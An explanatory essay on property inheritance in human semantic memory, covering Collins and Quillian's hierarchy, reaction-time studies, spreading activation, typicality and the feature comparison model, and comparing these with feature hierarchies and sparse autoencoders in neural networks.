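# Property inheritance in human semantic memory and feature hierarchies in neural networks

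## Concepts, properties and the two meanings of "feature"

Property inheritance means ascribing a property to a concept because a more general concept has it. Someone who knows that animals breathe and that a canary is an animal can say that canaries breathe without having heard or read it. Psychologists study this ability as part of semantic memory, which is general knowledge of concepts and facts, such as that canaries are yellow, rather than memory of particular events. Since 1969 they have argued about what kind of memory makes the inference possible. Researchers who study how neural networks work internally now face a related problem, because they find both general and specific concepts in language models and want to know how the two connect.

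Researchers use the same terms differently, which causes confusion. Linguists use "semantics" for word meaning, while memory researchers usually mean concepts. Partly for this reason, Reilly, Shain and colleagues (2024), in *What we mean when we say semantic*, had 52 specialists draft and vote on definitions of 17 terms. The online version, *Glossary in English*, defines a concept as a relatively stable unit of knowledge in long-term memory. A concept captures what a set of things have in common and lets people apply what they know to new instances, for example through inheritance, without learning about each one separately.

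Five concepts are enough to show the parts:

| Concept | Is a | Some properties |
|---|---|---|
| animal | | breathes, has skin |
| bird | animal | has wings, can fly |
| fish | animal | has fins, can swim |
| canary | bird | is yellow, can sing |
| penguin | bird | cannot fly, can swim |

The middle column holds the is-a relation, which links a specific concept to a more general one. Bird is the parent of canary, and canary is a child of bird. Because every canary is a bird, whatever is true of all birds is true of canaries, which greatly reduces what a person has to learn. Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic point out in *Semantic Memory Redux* that a person who had to learn separately that Scottish terriers have skin, livers and four-chambered hearts might never get round to learning the same facts about Airedales.

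Penguins complicate this. Most birds can fly, and people still believe that birds in general can fly after meeting a penguin. The usual solution, which goes back to the computer scientist Ross Quillian in the 1960s, is a default hierarchy, in which a category inherits its parent category's properties unless its own entry contains an exception.

### What a psychologist calls a feature

Psychologists generally call the entries in the right-hand column "features" or "semantic features". Reilly and colleagues' group defines a semantic feature as a component that relates to a concept, such as "has wings" for bird. A collection of these features approximates the concept. In the group, 98% of members endorsed this definition. Features in this sense are usually present or absent, though a researcher can weight them by importance.

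To collect them, researchers give people a word, ask them to list its common properties, and pool the lists. Each concept becomes a row of counts, and the overlap between two rows measures how similar the concepts are. The method favours properties that are easy to put into words, and it is slow. The largest collection that Reilly and colleagues cite covers nearly 4,500 concepts, while an adult's vocabulary is about 40,000 words.

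"Property" is a safer word for this because interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, use "feature" for something else. It is also an established term. Arnould's thesaurus entry *semantic feature* lists "attribute" and "semantic property" as synonyms.

### What an interpretability researcher calls a feature

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A language model produces a list at each layer for every piece of text it reads. A list of *m* activations is a point in a space of *m* dimensions, or equivalently an arrow from the origin to that point. A network feature is a variable that the network represents in these activations.

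Even within interpretability the word is unsettled. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) distinguishes four uses: a single neuron, a direction in the activation space, an element of a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). The direction is the most common theoretical assumption, under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. In symbols, the activation vector *h* for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum,

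$$h(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, w_j ,$$

where each $w_j$ is a fixed direction and $f_j(x)$ is a number that measures how strongly feature *j* is present in that input. If a network has a bird direction, a sentence about canaries should push the activations some distance along it, and a sentence about mortgages should not.

A property and a network feature are therefore different kinds of thing. "Has wings" is true of canaries whether or not anyone is thinking about wings, but a network feature for wings takes a value on each input, which may well be zero on the word "canary" in a sentence about coal mines. The table separates concepts from properties, but network features have no such division. One may correspond to a concept (bird), another to a property (yellow), and others to things nobody would list for any concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al.,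 2026) mentions a feature for words beginning with "w".

The hypothesis has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form looks false because several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak form has plenty of support, but Lee and colleagues object that it is hard to refute, since success with one feature in one model doesn't guarantee success with another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

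What a researcher finds in a network also depends on which variable they look for. Lee and colleagues describe a network that learned the board game Othello from records of play. A linear probe, meaning a readout that uses one direction per variable, correctly identified whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62–75% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the variable was whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network held the information, but not in the terms a person would most naturally use. A researcher who looks for "bird" and "animal" inside a network could miss information for the same reason.

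### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

A space of *m* dimensions has at most *m* directions at right angles to one another. A language model plausibly needs many more features than that. Superposition is the proposal that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up part of whatever is present along the directions that overlap with it.

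Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three directions of length one in a plane, 120 degrees apart, which could stand for, say, birds, French text and legal language. When only the bird feature is present, with value 1, a readout along the bird direction gives 1 and a readout along each of the others gives −½. Replacing negative readings with zero recovers all three values exactly, so in this case two dimensions represent three features without loss. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, just as it is when none is present, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases. Superposition works to the extent that features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present on any one input.

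Nobody hands the researcher the directions, however. The usual tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. An ordinary autoencoder, as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, passes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it, which forces it to compress. In an SAE the middle layer is much wider than the input, and the constraint falls on how much of that layer is active at once. In Shi and colleagues' notation the encoder and decoder are

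$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat{h} = Dz + c .$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector *h* by a matrix *U*, adds a bias *b*, and applies a function σ that sets negative results to zero. The outcome *z* is a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and a latent is active when its number is above zero. The decoder matrix *D* has one column per latent, and each column is a direction in the original activation space. Multiplying each column by its latent's value, adding the results and adding a constant *c* gives the reconstruction ĥ. In the original recipe, training adjusts all of these to make

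$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents, and the researcher chooses its weight λ.

The plane with three directions also shows why the sparsity penalty is needed. Those three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three values leaves the activation vector unchanged. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) produce the same vector and therefore the same reconstruction error, but the penalty is 1 for the first and 4 for the second. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions always has this kind of ambiguity. Using sparsity to resolve it relies on the assumption that the network itself has few features present at a time.

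A latent is part of the SAE and may or may not match a feature of the network, so careful writers keep the two terms apart. Good evaluation scores don't establish a match. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. The number of latents doesn't show how many features the network has either, because the researcher sets the width of the dictionary in advance. One SAE for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active.

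The penalty is lower when a single canary latent is active than when a bird latent and a yellow latent are both active. As a side effect, the canary latent can end up representing the general concept "bird" as well, so that the bird latent stays inactive on canaries. Researchers call this absorption.

### Four ways to have a hierarchy

The claim that a mind or a network "has a hierarchy" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

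The most literal kind of hierarchy is a stored set of entries joined by is-a links, which a process searches. The entry for canary points to bird, bird points to animal, and "breathes" is stored with animal, so the search follows two links to reach it. Collins and Quillian proposed this structure for human memory in 1969. However, a system could have only these links. If its search stops after one link, it will answer that canaries don't breathe. If it opens one entry at a time, the bird and canary entries are never active together. And if it labels entries with arbitrary serial numbers, the code for canary is no closer to the code for penguin than to the code for fish.

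In an activation hierarchy, the unit for bird is active whenever the unit for canary is. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) start from a similar expectation in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate all the latents that "shovel" does, plus some for "yellow". But in the SAEs they tested, adding an adjective often removed latents that the noun alone had activated. TopK SAEs, a popular design, cannot meet the expectation because they keep a fixed number of latents active, so each added latent displaces another. Even where an activation hierarchy holds, it may not affect the network's answers. If the bird unit is active for every canary and every penguin but no later layer reads it, the network may still answer that canaries have no wings. If the same network also has a very strong component for swimming, its representation of penguin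 will be closer to fish than to canary, even though penguin and canary both activate the bird unit.

The third possibility is distance. In the table's tree, canary and penguin are two links apart, and each is three links from fish. A network has a geometric hierarchy if the distances between its vectors follow that pattern, with canary and penguin close together and fish about equally far from both. *Knowledge Representations Derived From Semantic Fluency Data* contrasts path length in a semantic network with distance between vectors in a space. Distance between vectors depends heavily on the space. In Reilly and colleagues' example, knives and guns are far apart as kitchen implements and close together as weapons. *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes a small network in which the distances change with the task. When the task is to produce what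 a thing can do, bats lie closer to flying birds than penguins do, so no single tree fits every question. Even if the distances match a tree perfectly, the network needs no links and no bird unit, and an output layer trained on false statements could still attach "breathes" to only one of canary and penguin.

Finally, a system has a behavioural hierarchy if its answers respect inclusion, so that it calls a canary a bird and ascribes to canaries whatever it ascribes to all birds. A list of sentences such as "canaries breathe", "penguins breathe" and "fish breathe", each stored under an arbitrary code, can produce these answers without links, a bird unit or informative distances. People may well store some facts this way. Murphy and colleagues suggest that a person with long experience of killer whales might store directly that killer whales breathe air, though hardly anyone would store this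 about robins. But anyone told that a friend has bought a "muffelet", a new kind of dog, will expect it to have four legs and probably to bark, which a list with no entry for muffelets can't predict. Correct answers about familiar animals, whether from a person or a language model, could come from either a stored list or inference from the category.

Theories of human semantic memory differ on which of these hierarchies explains the behaviour. On the stored-hierarchy view, people hold is-a links in memory and follow them to infer that canaries breathe. On the comparison view, people store a list of properties for each concept, and judge that a canary is an animal by finding that the canary's list includes the properties of animals. On the distributed view, each concept is a pattern of activity over many shared units, and the overlap between the canary pattern and the patterns of other things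 that breathe leads people to infer that canaries breathe too.

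## The stored hierarchy of Collins and Quillian and its reaction-time tests

The stored-hierarchy view came out of an attempt to make a computer answer questions that nobody had prepared it for. Quillian (1966), in *Semantic Memory*, describes a network of word meanings, built by hand from dictionary definitions, and a program that searches it. Each meaning has its own node, which heads a definition made of pointers to the nodes of other words, joined by labelled links. One kind of link, the is-a relation, runs from a class to a larger class that contains it. Others mark modifiers, alternatives, or the subject and object of a relation. For example, the definition of "plant" mentions food only by pointing to the node for "food", where the program can find that word's definition.

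The pointers save space. Quillian imagines asking someone to say everything they know about machines. The answer could go on for days, and would eventually include the stop that keeps a typewriter's carriage from flying off. If each concept's entry held a full copy of every concept it involved, memory would fill with duplicates. Quillian concluded that both the program and a person should store a fact only when they can't infer it from others.

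To compare two words, the program worked outward from each in turn and tagged every node it reached with the starting word and the previous node. When it reached a node already tagged from the other word, it followed the tags back and turned the path into rough English. For "plant" and "live", it produced the statement that a plant gets food from air and that food is what a being has to take in to stay alive. The two halves came from different definitions, and nobody had entered the combination. Quillian compares this to concluding that A is greater than C after learning that A is greater than B and B is greater than C. The demonstrations were small because the computer could hold the definitions of only about twenty words at a time.

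In Quillian's network, any word could head a hierarchy when a search started from it, and the same word could sit under many others, so the network had no fixed tree. Some earlier programs had kept everything in a single predefined hierarchy, which Quillian thought too rigid for the range of things people know. The tree that students now associate with Quillian is a small piece of such a network, simplified for an experiment.

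### Climbing from canary to animal

Quillian collaborated on the experiment with the psychologist Allan Collins. According to Baylor University's student laboratory manual *Lab 8. Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*, Collins thought Quillian's work might explain how people store knowledge. *Capturing Concepts in a Semantic Net*, a report from the company where Quillian worked, presents the format both as a way to store facts in a computer and as a theory of human long-term memory.

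Collins and Quillian (1969) assumed cognitive economy, which means that human memory stores a property once, at the most general concept it applies to. "Has skin", for example, is stored only at animal. They also assumed that a search starts at the subject of the sentence, checks the properties there, and follows the is-a link upward if it finds no match, with each step up taking time.

For "a canary can sing", the search opens the entry for canary, finds singing and stops. For "a canary can fly", the canary entry lists yellow and singing but not flight, so the search moves to bird and finds flight there. For "a canary has skin", it has to open canary, then bird, then animal.

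| Sentence | Entries opened | Links climbed | Average time for such sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canary can sing | canary | 0 | about 1.3 s |
| A canary can fly | canary, bird | 1 | just under 1.4 s |
| A canary has skin | canary, bird, animal | 2 | just under 1.5 s |

People read each sentence and pressed one button for true and another for false. Baylor University puts the cost of each extra level at about 75 milliseconds, so for *n* links the time is roughly

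$$T(n) \approx T_0 + 75n \ \text{ms},$$

where $T_0$ covers reading the sentence, checking the starting entry and pressing the button. This is the distance effect. Statements about category membership, such as "a canary is a bird" and "a canary is an animal", showed about the same slope. That agreement is a point in the model's favour, because the climb from bird to animal should take equally long whatever the person is looking for at the top.

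The model covers only true sentences. People can reject "a shark plays basketball" because sharks have no arms, or because the ocean has no basketball courts, and Collins and Quillian found no good general account of how they do it. Even for true sentences, inferring memory structure from reaction times requires that the sentences differ only in how many levels of the hierarchy people must search. "A canary has skin" sounds odd, and most people have probably never heard it. An odd sentence might take longer to confirm whether or not people search a hierarchy.

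### Exceptions, and parents that disagree

The model needs few additions to handle exceptions. A search that starts at penguin finds "cannot fly" before it reaches "can fly" at bird, so the exception overrides the general property if the search stops at the first entry that answers the question. A search from emperor penguin also reaches penguin before bird, so emperor penguins inherit the exception.

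Allowing exceptions means that inheritance is no longer strict deduction. "Birds can fly" no longer means that every bird can fly, and a property is inherited only if no lower entry blocks it. The hierarchy also saves less space as the number of exceptions grows.

Stopping at the first answer works if each concept has only one parent, as in Collins and Quillian's tree. In ordinary knowledge, and in Quillian's original network, a concept can have several. If someone classifies canary as both a bird and a pet, and believes that birds live outdoors and pets live indoors, the search finds two contradictory answers, each one link away. The 1969 model has no rule for this case. In artificial intelligence the problem became known as the Nixon diamond, because Richard Nixon was a Quaker, and so by default a pacifist, but also a Republican, and so by default not one. Some systems draw no conclusion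 when defaults conflict, and others choose one of the answers. Storing the answer directly with canary also resolves the conflict, but then the property is no longer inherited.

Counting links can fail even when the right answer is obvious. If someone learns separately that emperor penguins are birds, "emperor penguin" has direct links to both "bird" and "penguin", so "can fly" ties with "cannot fly". In the 1980s the computer scientist David Touretzky proposed ignoring the count and preferring the penguin entry, because penguins are a kind of bird. This gives the right answer for emperor penguins but doesn't help with the pet canary, since neither pets nor birds are a subcategory of the other.

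### Distance or familiarity?

Conrad (1972) suspected that the reaction times had little to do with climbing the hierarchy. Collins and Quillian had relied on intuition to decide which property belonged at which level. Conrad instead asked people to describe things such as canaries, birds and animals, and counted how often they mentioned each property for each word. Most of the properties that Collins and Quillian had placed directly with a concept were ones that people often mentioned for it. For example, people often say that canaries sing but hardly ever say that they have skin. When Conrad separated how often a property was mentioned from the number of links, people confirmed frequently mentioned properties faster than rarely mentioned ones, while the number of links made little consistent difference.

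Conrad's result is a serious problem for cognitive economy. If people can quickly confirm any property they often connect with a low-level concept, the simplest explanation is that they store the property with that concept, whether or not it also applies to concepts higher in the hierarchy. The result is weaker evidence against the is-a links, since the frequency of properties can't explain why "a canary is an animal" takes longer to confirm than "a canary is a bird". But a similar explanation is possible, because people presumably meet "canary" with "bird" more often than with "animal".

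In 1970 Loftus, Freedman and Loftus, in *Retrieval of words from subordinate and superordinate categories in semantic hierarchies*, showed 32 students the name of a category and timed how long they took to name a member. The categories came in 20 nested pairs, such as animal and bird, or beverage and alcoholic beverage. Students took 1.60 seconds on average for the broad categories and 1.49 for the narrow ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This result at first appears to be further evidence against the model.

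This counts against the idea that everyone must search memory from the top of one tree, because narrow categories would then take longer to reach. As Loftus and colleagues point out, it doesn't count against Quillian's network, where reading the word "bird" leads straight to the node for bird without passing through animal first. The more frequent the name of a category's most common member was in English, the faster people responded (the correlation was 0.62). As in Conrad's task, familiarity predicted response times and position in the hierarchy did not.

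Experimenters don't know how each participant's memory is structured. Someone who thinks of four-legged mammals as a group may have an extra entry between dog and animal. A person who has often heard that whales are mammals may have stored that as a fact and not need to infer it. In some experiments, people even confirmed a distant category faster than a near one, the opposite of what the hierarchy predicts.

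### Spreading activation and its price

Collins and Loftus (1975), in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, replied that critics had misread Quillian, partly on cognitive economy, and added new assumptions. They defended a weak version of cognitive economy, in which someone who learns that an unfamiliar creature is a bird doesn't immediately copy every property of birds into its entry, but may well store "can fly" there if they later hear directly that it can. A strong version would require people to erase "can fly" from robin once they learned that birds in general fly. Conrad's frequently mentioned properties cause no difficulty for the weak version, since people have stored them more than once.

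The new theory also gave links different strengths. Activation starts at the concepts in the statement and spreads along their links, more readily along strong ones, fading as it goes. Where activation from two concepts meets, the person evaluates the connection, and answers once enough evidence has built up for or against the statement. People are slow to verify "A canary has skin" because the links involved are weak or indirect. They can verify "A whale is a mammal" quickly because they have learned it as a fact.

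With these changes the theory could account for Loftus's production experiments, Conrad's results and several findings on how well members fit their categories. They also removed most of what had made the 1969 model testable. In that model, a statement that spans two links must take longer to verify than one that spans a single link. If the two-link statement is faster, a researcher using the revised theory can add a direct link or strengthen an existing one. Unless researchers set the link strengths using evidence other than the reaction times, the theory can fit almost any order of times.

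One way around this is to estimate the strengths separately by counting how often people name a member when they list a category. Network search theories, as Hampton (1997) describes them, attribute differences in categorization speed to the strength of the is-a link between a member and its category, which grows with use. In Hampton's data, naming frequency affected categorization times separately from how representative the member was, and a priming task removed only the effect of frequency. Anderson (1983) derived a different prediction from spreading activation. If the activation at a node divides among the paths that leave it, the more facts a person has linked to a concept, the more slowly they should retrieve any one of them.

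Priming is the best-known evidence that activation spreads. In an example from Baylor University, a person typically takes about 600 milliseconds to recognise "nurse" as a word, but about 550 just after seeing "doctor". A nurse isn't a kind of doctor, and the result would be the same if memory contained no is-a links, so evidence for spreading activation is not evidence for inheritance through a hierarchy.

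### Teaching people a hierarchy from scratch

Murphy and colleagues re-examined the distance effect, avoiding the problem of prior knowledge by teaching people four-level hierarchies they couldn't have met before. After learning a hierarchy, people judged sentences of the form "All S are P", in which the terms were one, two or three links apart.

In one experiment, 24 students studied ten kinds of coloured shape whose attributes nested inside one another, but nobody mentioned a hierarchy. In one version, every dotted shape was green, every green shape was large, and every large shape was on the left of the screen. In each of 30 presentations, the students read a list of a shape's attributes and then saw the shape. If they had built a hierarchy, they should have been faster to confirm that dotted things are green than that dotted things are on the left. There was no reliable difference, but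 students were slower when the subject term was more general. Times for one-link sentences rose from about 2.2 seconds at the bottom level to 2.7 near the top, where accuracy fell to 57%. Murphy and colleagues think that the students recalled examples and checked them, which would take longer for large shapes because there were four times as many of them as dotted ones.

Another experiment used drawings of bugs in named categories. The broadest categories differed only in body shape. Each lower level added a distinction, first in pattern, then legs, then colour. Students studied a sheet of pictures for every category at every level and had to name the bugs correctly before moving on. Of 33 students, 23 learned the material well enough for analysis. They were fastest and most accurate when the two categories were furthest apart, the reverse of the predicted distance effect.

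Murphy and colleagues favour the explanation that people compared properties. To confirm that a bug category belongs to one of the broadest groups, people need to check only body shape, whereas to confirm that it belongs to the group just above it, they need to check shape, pattern and legs.

In a further experiment, 20 students learned nearly the same tree of names without any bugs. They studied a diagram until they could draw it from memory. This should have been close to ideal for the Collins and Quillian model, since students had only the links to learn, but the distance effect was again reversed. Comparing properties can't explain the reversal, because the categories had no properties. Murphy and colleagues suspect that students remembered which side of the diagram each name was on. The two broadest categories headed the left and right halves, so remembering a name's side was enough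 to match it to its top category.

Only the last experiment produced the predicted pattern. It used the same names and tree, but its 22 students saw neither pictures nor a diagram. They memorised 16 separate sentences such as "All PIMs are BOTs", each linking a category to the one directly above it. In the test, they also judged sentences that followed from two or three of these. The table gives average times, in seconds, to confirm true sentences about the most specific categories. Except among the students who saw the shapes, about half of each group learned the specific categories first and the rest learned the general ones first.

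| What people had learned | 1 link | 2 links | 3 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Bugs, specific categories first | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Bugs, general categories first | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Tree diagram, specific first | 4.9 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Tree diagram, general first | 5.7 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Pairs of names, specific first | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of names, general first | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |

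The one-link sentences in the last two rows were the ones that students had memorised, so they should be fast under any theory. The more important comparison is between two links and three, because students had to infer the answer to both. That difference was reliable. Accuracy dropped from 87% for the memorised sentences to 67% and 69% for the inferred ones. Finding a distance effect here also rules out the explanation that the names or the test had hidden one in the earlier experiments.

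Each extra link added nearly two seconds, more than twenty times the 75 milliseconds that Collins and Quillian found. New nonsense names would slow anyone down, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts that people who confirm "a canary has skin" in a second and a half are using a faster version of the same process.

The experiments were small and each hierarchy was new, and knowledge built up over years may be organised differently. Murphy and colleagues guess that practice would make the response times more similar rather than produce a distance effect, but they didn't test this. The bug experiment also gave people little reason to infer anything, because they saw the bugs under both their broadest and narrowest names, which often doesn't happen in real learning. All four experiments tested whether one category falls under another. None taught people a property of only a general category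 and then asked about its members, which would have tested cognitive economy directly.

### When inference is still needed

This doesn't rule out inheritance. Murphy and colleagues keep Quillian's idea mainly because of cases like the muffelet, the unfamiliar kind of dog, where comparison can't work because people have not yet linked any properties to the name. People can inherit properties for familiar animals too. They have seen hundreds of squirrels and are sure that squirrels breathe, though few can remember noticing one do it.

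Murphy and colleagues conclude that climbing a hierarchy is a slow fallback that people use when they have no stored fact and no quicker method. Quillian's scheme saves memory, but storing "breathes" with many concepts makes more sense if memory is plentiful and time is short.

The muffelet example supports only part of the 1969 model. It shows that people can take a property from a general concept and apply it to a new one, but not that they follow several links up the hierarchy to do so. "Dog" could be stored with its own copies of "breathes" and "has skin", in which case one step would be enough.

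### What the model predicts for a network

Applied to a neural network, the strict version of the model makes a definite claim about where knowledge is. The network would attach "breathes" to its representation of animal and to nothing more specific. Its representation of canary would contribute only what is special to canaries, and a connection through bird to animal would supply the rest. A researcher could test this by removing one part and asking the network about the others. For animal, bird, fish, canary and penguin, the strict model predicts the following:

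| Part removed | Knowledge lost | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|
| animal | that canaries, penguins and fish breathe and have skin | that canaries fly and sing; that penguins cannot fly |
| bird | that canaries fly; that canaries and penguins have wings, breathe and have skin | that fish breathe; that canaries sing; that penguins cannot fly |
| the link from canary to bird | that canaries fly, have wings, breathe and have skin | everything about penguins and fish |

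Removing bird eliminates the model's knowledge that canaries breathe, as well as its knowledge that they have wings, because the only route from canary to animal runs through bird. The right-hand column is as important as the middle one because damage to almost any part of a network can make its answers worse, so a loss supports the model only if the more specific knowledge survives. The model also predicts that a new property attached to bird will appear at once in answers about canaries and penguins, without any training on either, unless an exception blocks it.

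The weaker cognitive economy of Collins and Loftus predicts that removing a general concept from a neural network would cause uneven losses. If a fact about a particular animal appeared often in the training data, the network may store a separate copy with that animal, and the copy would survive the removal. A network that lost the concept "animal" might still answer that killer whales breathe air, which people have reason to write about, but no longer answer that robins do.

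## Typical and untypical members in people, embeddings and sparse autoencoders

Typicality is how good an example of its category people judge a member to be. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and they are generally faster for more typical members of a category. In a tree like Collins and Quillian's, robin and penguin should take equally long, because each is one link below bird. Typicality matters for inheritance because the properties of a general concept may fit some of its members much better than others.

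The psychologist Eleanor Rosch measured typicality by asking people to rate how well each member of a category fitted their idea or image of it, on a scale from 1 (the best examples) to 7. The instructions for one such task explained that an orange-red is still red, but a pure red is a better example. Similarly, a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, regardless of which one a person would rather own.

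### Family resemblance

Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed in *Family Resemblances* that a member of a category is more typical the more properties it shares with the other members. The title phrase comes from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that the things a word refers to need not all have a property in common. Each may instead resemble some of the others in different ways, as relatives do.

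To test this, they took 20 members from each of six categories: furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing. Each of 400 students had a minute and a half per item to list the properties of six items, so that 20 students described each one. Two judges then removed properties that were plainly false and added ones that were plainly true of an item but that nobody had happened to list for it. Rosch and Mervis gave each property a weight, the number of members of the category that had it, and added up the weights of each member's properties:

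$$F(i) = \sum_{p \in P(i)} n_p ,$$

where $P(i)$ is the set of properties of member *i* and $n_p$ is the number of members with property *p*. Birds were not among the six categories, but five birds and six properties, chosen here for illustration, show the arithmetic:

| | has feathers | can fly | nests in trees | sings | swims | is yellow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | | | 14 |
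| canary | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | | 1 | 15 |
| hawk | 5 | 4 | 3 | | | | 12 |
| duck | 5 | 4 | | | 2 | | 11 |
| penguin | 5 | | | | 2 | | 7 |

Penguins score low because they share only feathers with most of the others. Canaries score higher than robins only because they are yellow, a feature no other bird in the table has. Rosch and Mervis also calculated a version that uses the natural logarithm of each weight, since the difference between 18 and 19 members may matter less than the difference between one and two. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so being yellow adds nothing in this version. Robins and canaries tie at 4.8, and penguins score 2.3.

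They compared the ranking by score with the ranking by typicality, using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlations ran from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, and the logarithmic version gave almost the same results. (Theorists who study simple linear networks arrive at a similar weighted sum of properties as their definition of typicality.)

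In four of the six categories, all 20 members shared only one property, and in the other two they shared none. For fruit, the shared property was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Typical members had far more in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 properties and the five least typical shared 2, while for clothing the numbers were 21 and 0. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people think of the best examples when they hear a category's name, and so feel sure that its members have a lot in common. If so, people may know that robins and similar birds can fly and extend this to birds in general, rather than storing "can fly" with "bird" and applying it to each kind of bird.

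Familiarity could explain some of this, because people come across cars more often than blimps. Experiments with invented categories can separate typicality from familiarity. Shoben, Rips and Smith (1978), in *Issues in Semantic Memory*, describe a study in which Rosch, Simpson and Miller taught people to sort 12 letter strings into two categories. People learned and classified a string faster, and rated it as more typical, if it shared more letters with the rest of its category. The results were similar even when the experimenters showed the less typical strings more often during learning. Typicality effects therefore don't require differences in familiarity. Familiarity probably adds to them in everyday categories, though, since Hampton found that naming frequency had a separate effect there.

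### When the distant category is faster

Rips, Shoben and Smith (1973) timed people as they confirmed statements about birds and mammals. For birds, the response times matched the order of categories in the tree. For mammals, people were faster to confirm that a dog is an animal than that a dog is a mammal, although mammal lies between dog and animal in the tree. A search that climbs one link at a time can't produce this result.

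Rips and colleagues proposed that the times depend on similarity instead. They had people rate how similar pairs of animals were and turned the ratings into maps on which similar animals lay close together. The two main dimensions of the maps seemed to represent size and ferocity. Distances on the maps helped predict how long people took to categorize an animal.

Caramazza, Hersh and Torgerson (1976), in *Subjective Structures and Operations in Semantic Memory*, objected that these maps fitted the ratings poorly, with correlations of 0.68 for birds and 0.65 for mammals. They also thought the maps mixed up how similar two members at the same level are, such as a lion and a mouse, with how well a member represents its category, such as a rabbit representing mammals. They had 15 students rate the similarity of all 435 pairs of 30 animals (ten birds, ten fish and ten mammals), and 16 others judge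 whether the animals in each pair belonged to the same category. The more similar two members of a category were, the faster people answered "same". Adding separate typicality ratings didn't improve the prediction of response times in this task.

### The feature comparison model

Smith, Shoben and Rips turned the idea into a model in 1974. As Shoben and colleagues describe it, each concept has a list of features, or properties, that range from defining to merely characteristic. For bird, being animate and having feathers are defining, while being a certain size is characteristic.

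To judge whether one thing is a kind of another, a person first compares all the properties of both concepts, defining or not, to get an overall similarity. If the similarity is above an upper threshold, they answer "true". If it is below a lower threshold, they answer "false". If it is between the two, they move to a slower second stage, in which they check whether the first concept has all the defining properties of the second.

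| Pair | Overall similarity | Second stage? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, bird | high | no | fast "true" |
| pencil, bird | low | no | fast "false" |
| penguin, bird | intermediate | yes | slow "true" |
| bat, bird | intermediate | yes | slow "false" |

The model can also explain why people accept "a dog is an animal" faster than "a dog is a mammal", if they find a dog more similar to their idea of an animal than to their idea of a mammal. They can then accept "animal" on the first comparison but need the second stage for "mammal". Unlike the 1969 hierarchy, the model also gives an account of how people reject false statements.

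The model has no is-a links, so people use the properties of penguins to work out that they are birds. Those properties have to include being animate and having feathers, or the second stage would fail. Every concept therefore needs its own copy of the general properties, which is the opposite of cognitive economy. If the model is right, a person who says that penguins have feathers is usually retrieving that property from the concept penguin, not inheriting it from bird.

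The evidence on false statements is less favourable to the model, which predicts that people reject very dissimilar pairs fastest. In the same-or-different task that Caramazza and colleagues used, similarity didn't predict how quickly people answered "different". That task compares two animals rather than an animal and a category, so it tests the prediction only indirectly.

A bigger problem is that it is hard to say what the defining properties of furniture would be, and Rosch and Mervis's counts suggest that there may not be any. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked 30 students in two separate sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a category. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and often changed their answers between sessions. Checking against a fixed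 definition should give slow but consistent answers in such cases. Shoben and colleagues' continuum from defining to characteristic properties also doesn't specify which properties the second stage checks.

Birds are easier to define than furniture, since all birds have feathers and no other living animals do. Typicality ratings also don't show that a category lacks a definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found in 1983 that people rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though odd numbers have a clear definition. A model with only the first stage would also have trouble, because bats resemble typical birds in some ways that penguins don't. To classify both correctly, a model has to give feathers more weight than flight.

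### Peruvian ducks

Typicality also affects how confidently people extend a category's properties to its subcategories. In *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007) asked people how likely it was that statements such as "ducks have webbed feet" were true. Ratings were lower for quacking ducks, lower again for baby ducks, and lowest for baby Peruvian ducks, a pattern called the modifier effect. Coming from Peru has no obvious bearing on a duck's feet, and nearly all ducks quack, so "quacking" should barely narrow the category.

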